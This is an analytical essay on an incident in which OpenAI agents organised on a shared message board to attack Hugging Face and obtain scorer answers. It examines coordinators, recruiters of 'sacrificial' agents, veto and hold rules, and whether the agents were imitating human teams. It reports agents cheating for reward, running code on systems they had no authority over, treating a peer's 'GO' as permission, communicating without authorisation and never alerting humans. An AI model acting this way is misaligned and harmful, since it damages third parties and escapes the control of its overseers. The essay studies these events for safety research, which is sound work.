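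About ten hours later, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget left. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to credit the founder. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. In its reasoning, the newcomer called the founder its predecessor and decided to thank it.

A departing employee might do much the same for a replacement, but there was also a practical reason to hand the work to whichever agent could continue it longest. Since the newcomer had the same task, the founder had little reason to fear that it would pursue a different goal. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the newcomer the "new boss", but the founder seems to have passed on mostly research. The newcomer itself built up the job of coordinator.

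### One coordinator among several

The new coordinator noted in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Agents that accepted an assignment often split it and passed parts to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9, about 5 percent by July 11, and about 10 percent across all its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent. Even 17 percent is more than the coordinator's overall 10 percent share of assignments, which would make sense if one assignment could lead to several more.

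The coordinator often appointed a recruiter for experiments that were likely to end the run of the agent performing them. The recruiter was a long-running agent that looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. On one project, the coordinator appointed three agents in turn to lead the research and find volunteers. Many attempts failed before one recruit, with technical help from several other agents, produced a useful result.

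The coordinator almost certainly took a role in the strict sense, because coordinating and recruiting are distinct functions and it kept giving assignments for about two days. For most of the other agents, nobody has published a measure of whether their work stayed stable.

The evidence for hierarchy is also incomplete, because the published figures mostly count assignments that agents sent or received, not those they carried out. Nor did a single chain of command last. By July 11, other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, were directing the attack on Hugging Face, and the earlier coordinator played only a minor part. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once for unknown reasons, and by then all eleven agents the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The attack soon wound down, but so many ordinary agents had also stopped that this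 is weak evidence of how much the rest depended on leaders.

The agents' message board seems to have been closer to a busy forum with several organisers than to the "sprawling hierarchy" Axios describes. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by content, excluding files, about 53 percent shared information or ideas, 27 percent were questions or requests, and only 5 percent were for coordination, such as plans, claims and vetoes. The coordination figure is probably too low, because the investigators sorted messages by their opening codes, and at least one of the coordinator's own assignments began with the code for a reply.

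### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

The agents developed a small set of rules for sharing resources. An owner was responsible for a resource or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, STOP to tell them to stop what they were doing, and VETO to block a proposal.

In one case, a team shared a file that only its owner, agent B, was allowed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, unsure whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that a teammate had once waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself.

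The rules didn't always work this well. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another agent obeyed a hold even though it could see many others breaking it. A third found that somebody had changed its work despite its HOLD, and suspected recklessness or malice. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

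Agents could also veto a proposal on moral grounds. One asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected appears to be the one whose discoveries had made the attack possible, and the attack was a much more serious violation than the email would have been.

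On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. In at least one case, an agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Whose goal were the agents pursuing?

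Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They had AI agents tag each one's reasons for joining, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or earlier attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
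| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software that its task targeted | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nobody checked these tags in detail. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents hoped to find something that would help with their own tasks, and only a minority mentioned an assignment or their peers. Joining the attack is therefore poor evidence of goal adoption. Any of the three marks of goal adoption would be better evidence: a setback to the agent's own task, persistence or carry-over.

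Agents took risks for what they called the collective, but many thought they had little to lose. They believed the scorer would fail any agent that had already seen its answer by a forbidden route, and they called such agents "poisoned". One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it would give up nothing by volunteering and could save hundreds of others. In fact, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so these agents could have passed with the answers they had. Because they didn't know they were giving up that chance, their sacrifice doesn't show that they valued the group's aim above their own.

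An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task. At first it reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Then it tried to put off the experiment by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. KAM1196A wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to go ahead, citing fairness, the value to many others and its own reduced prospects. The investigators didn't confirm that it ran the experiment. Its reasoning could support learned obedience, a habit of maximising the group's reward, or the human practice of keeping one's word, so an agent's stated reasons do little to show which explanation is right.

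The agent that withdrew, 49903, had proposed a kind of experiment that would report to the board after the agent running it had finished, and several others quickly tried it. When its own turn came, 49903 estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent to its own task. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

Suppose an agent helps when

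$$wB > C,$$

where $B$ is the benefit to the group, $C$ is the loss that the agent expects for its own task, and $w$ is how much the group's benefit counts for it. A poisoned agent believes that $C$ is close to zero, so even a very small $w$ is enough. For 49903, $B$ was small and $C$ was not. Both choices are consistent with agents that cared a little about the group and much more about their own tasks. KAM1196A may have cared more, but it too had marked down its own chances.

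Agents that arranged for results to reach the board after they had finished are better evidence. They couldn't gain anything from those results, and some of them noted this and called the act altruistic. They had probably taken on an aim beyond their own scores. But they made these arrangements while they were still running and could read the other agents' messages, so these cases don't test whether the aim would outlast the request.

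The transcripts may contain a natural test of this. During the incident, some agents' containers (the isolated computers they worked on) were reset, which also returned the agents' memory to an earlier state. One agent later saw messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember. Researchers could look for agents that had lost all memory of a group project and check whether they resumed it before rereading the board. If they resumed it only after rereading, the aim was stored in the messages and not in the agents.

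Carry-over has some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might help the group. One observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others built tools that nobody had requested, such as logs that automatically notified everyone of resets. Since such resources might also have helped the agents that collected them, only agents that expected no benefit for themselves clearly show carry-over.

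In another example from OpenAI, an agent accepted permission from a peer that had no power to give it. The agent aimed to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, calling this an authorisation. OpenAI presents this as one agent taking a goal from another, but the first agent already had that aim before the message arrived.

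### What OpenAI thinks caused it

OpenAI lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident: agents cheated to obtain reward, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from one another. Explaining how the agents organised themselves partly means explaining why they adopted one another's goals, but OpenAI's multi-agent training explanation mainly concerns the communication.

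In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that this training uses a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a small number of sub-agents. In rare cases, agents in training also communicated when they didn't have the tool. On May 12, for example, an agent left a note asking any other agent to upload a file it was missing. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. Training then reinforced the use of such channels.

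This gives OpenAI's explanation a clear advantage over imitation. The main model was in training while an earlier board was active. OpenAI wiped that board on July 6, so the agents in the incident couldn't read it, but training on runs that used it may have taught the model to look for peers, ask them for help and share what it found. If so, the agents may have been repeating what earlier agents had done rather than imitating human teamwork.

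OpenAI's evidence doesn't show where the agents' readiness to contact each other came from. Its reviews of one training run that contributed to the main model found that unauthorised communication became much more serious over the run, with more agents sharing data they shouldn't have, but the overall rate hardly changed. That run may have made the behaviour worse, but the readiness seems to have existed already. It could have come from earlier multi-agent training, as OpenAI believes, or from pretraining. To find out, OpenAI would have to test versions of the model from before any training with the collaboration tool, which it doesn't report doing.

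Staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also argue that training models to serve as sub-agents may lead them to coordinate without authorisation. They had no access to OpenAI's data, so they had to make assumptions about how the training worked. One OpenAI researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration could explain why agents followed requests from the board. The investigators didn't examine this because it was outside their remit.

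Training of this kind fits the assignments well. A coordinator that splits up a problem and sends the parts to named agents is acting as an orchestrator, and an agent that accepts its part is acting as a sub-agent. The training doesn't explain the sacrifices unless the agents shared a reward, and OpenAI doesn't mention one. Agents trained in a small tree of helpers with one shared task would also have little need for vetoes or a way to replace an absent owner.

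### What imitation adds

No researcher seems to have argued at length that these agents were imitating human teams. The essay *Glimpses of superintelligence* comes close when it compares them with people who realised that the fastest way to pursue a mission was to build a great team. But it treats this as a sign that intelligence generalises, and so explains the team as something the agents worked out would be useful. The case for imitation has to come from the details of what the agents did.

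The agents' use of words like "owner", "team", "deadline" and "predecessor" is weak evidence that they were imitating human teamwork. A language model learns its vocabulary from human text, so an agent that had learned to delegate purely from reward would still use these words.

One agent's excitement is also weak evidence of imitation. It wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board and realised that there were other agents. A person might react that way to meeting colleagues after working alone, and it isn't obvious why reward during training would favour the reaction. But the same model wrote "BOOM! It works" about a technical success, so it may have reasoned in an excitable style about anything that looked like progress.

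The rules are more interesting because they affected what agents did. When B went missing, D consulted its team, announced a deadline and acted, and the owner thanked it afterwards. Contributors to public software projects often handle an absent maintainer in a similar way, and the board's owners, volunteers and public objections resemble such a project more than a company. But this comparison was made after the incident, and a prediction made beforehand would have been much more convincing. D also took its precedent from a teammate's earlier action, so it was copying another agent at least as directly as it was copying people.

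Usefulness and copying could both have helped personal mailboxes spread. The first agent to create one received no messages in it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea, because the main list of messages had become too long to read easily. A third agent created its own mailbox about eight hours after that, and within minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the format. Human inboxes may have suggested the idea, but the agents also had a practical reason to want mailboxes, and at least one learned the convention from another agent.

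The best evidence for imitation comes from cases where agents kept the form of a practice but lost its purpose. A 40-second window for objections is too short for almost anyone to use, and a signature protects nobody if the reader doesn't check it. An agent that had worked out why groups consult their members would have waited longer or not asked at all. There are also more mundane explanations, such as agents misjudging how long others take to read a message. One or two examples are too few to tell whether these were habits or accidents.

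### What imitation explains badly

Wijk and colleagues looked on the board for agents that let others do the work, as some people do in human teams. They didn't notice any, although agents did prefer work that also helped with their own tasks. They found very few explicit trades of favours. Most agents shared discoveries freely with strangers, and some joined a project without much thought about whether it would help them. The agents were much more trusting than people in an ordinary workplace. Their trust makes more sense if training had taught them to treat any other agent as a partner, or if they recognised that they were copies with the same problem.

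The agents' sacrifices also have few parallels in accounts of office work, where people might stay late to help colleagues but would rarely agree to be destroyed for a test result. One agent received permission for an experiment only if it would accept "permadeath", a video game term for a character's irreversible death. The agents' frequent talk of a swarm or a collective is closer to science fiction about hives than to office language, and Lu and colleagues found that some models represent collective beings as a distinct kind of character. The agents may well have been imitating something they had read, but these parts of their behaviour don't support the claim that they were imitating human teamwork.

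An employee who discovers that colleagues are breaking into another company might tell a manager or the security department. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. By contrast, Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, tried to email Anthropic's security team. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents in this incident had no user to talk to and no obvious way to report anything. But none of them looked for a way to report, although they were very resourceful in pursuing other goals.

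Agents were more inclined to follow one another. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then noted "peers doing it" and decided to continue. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points to this remark and warns that misaligned behaviour picked up from the context may spread across many copies at once. People also excuse themselves by pointing to their peers, so imitation could explain the remark, but so could language models' general tendency to continue whatever pattern is in front of them. Some agents read the same board, called the attack unethical and left. If the imitation account is right, they may have taken the thread for a crime, while the others may have taken it for a team project. However, many of those that stayed also knew that the attack was wrong, so different readings of the thread can't fully explain why some agents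 left and others stayed.

Outsiders can't reanalyse the board because most of the messages and transcripts aren't public. About 18,000 posts on a public wiki, which observers have separately attributed to OpenAI's agents, might help. Researchers could count how many assignments each agent gave there, and check whether the same agents kept giving them and whether conventions such as owners and holds appeared again. They would first need to confirm who wrote the posts, since a public wiki may be open to anyone. Without the agents' prompts, tasks and private reasoning, it would also be very hard to judge whether an agent gave up anything to help another. If the posts came from agents in training, researchers couldn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reward.

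A direct experiment would be more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the incident and is publicly available, so researchers could put copies of it on a similar board in a sealed environment, with harmless tasks. They could tell the agents that nobody reads the board more than once every ten minutes, then measure how long each agent waits for objections before it acts. An agent that consults the others because their objections are useful should wait at least ten minutes. If it understands the ten-minute rule but still allows only 40 seconds, it is probably following a custom it learned elsewhere. Researchers could then check whether a base model continues the same thread in the same way.
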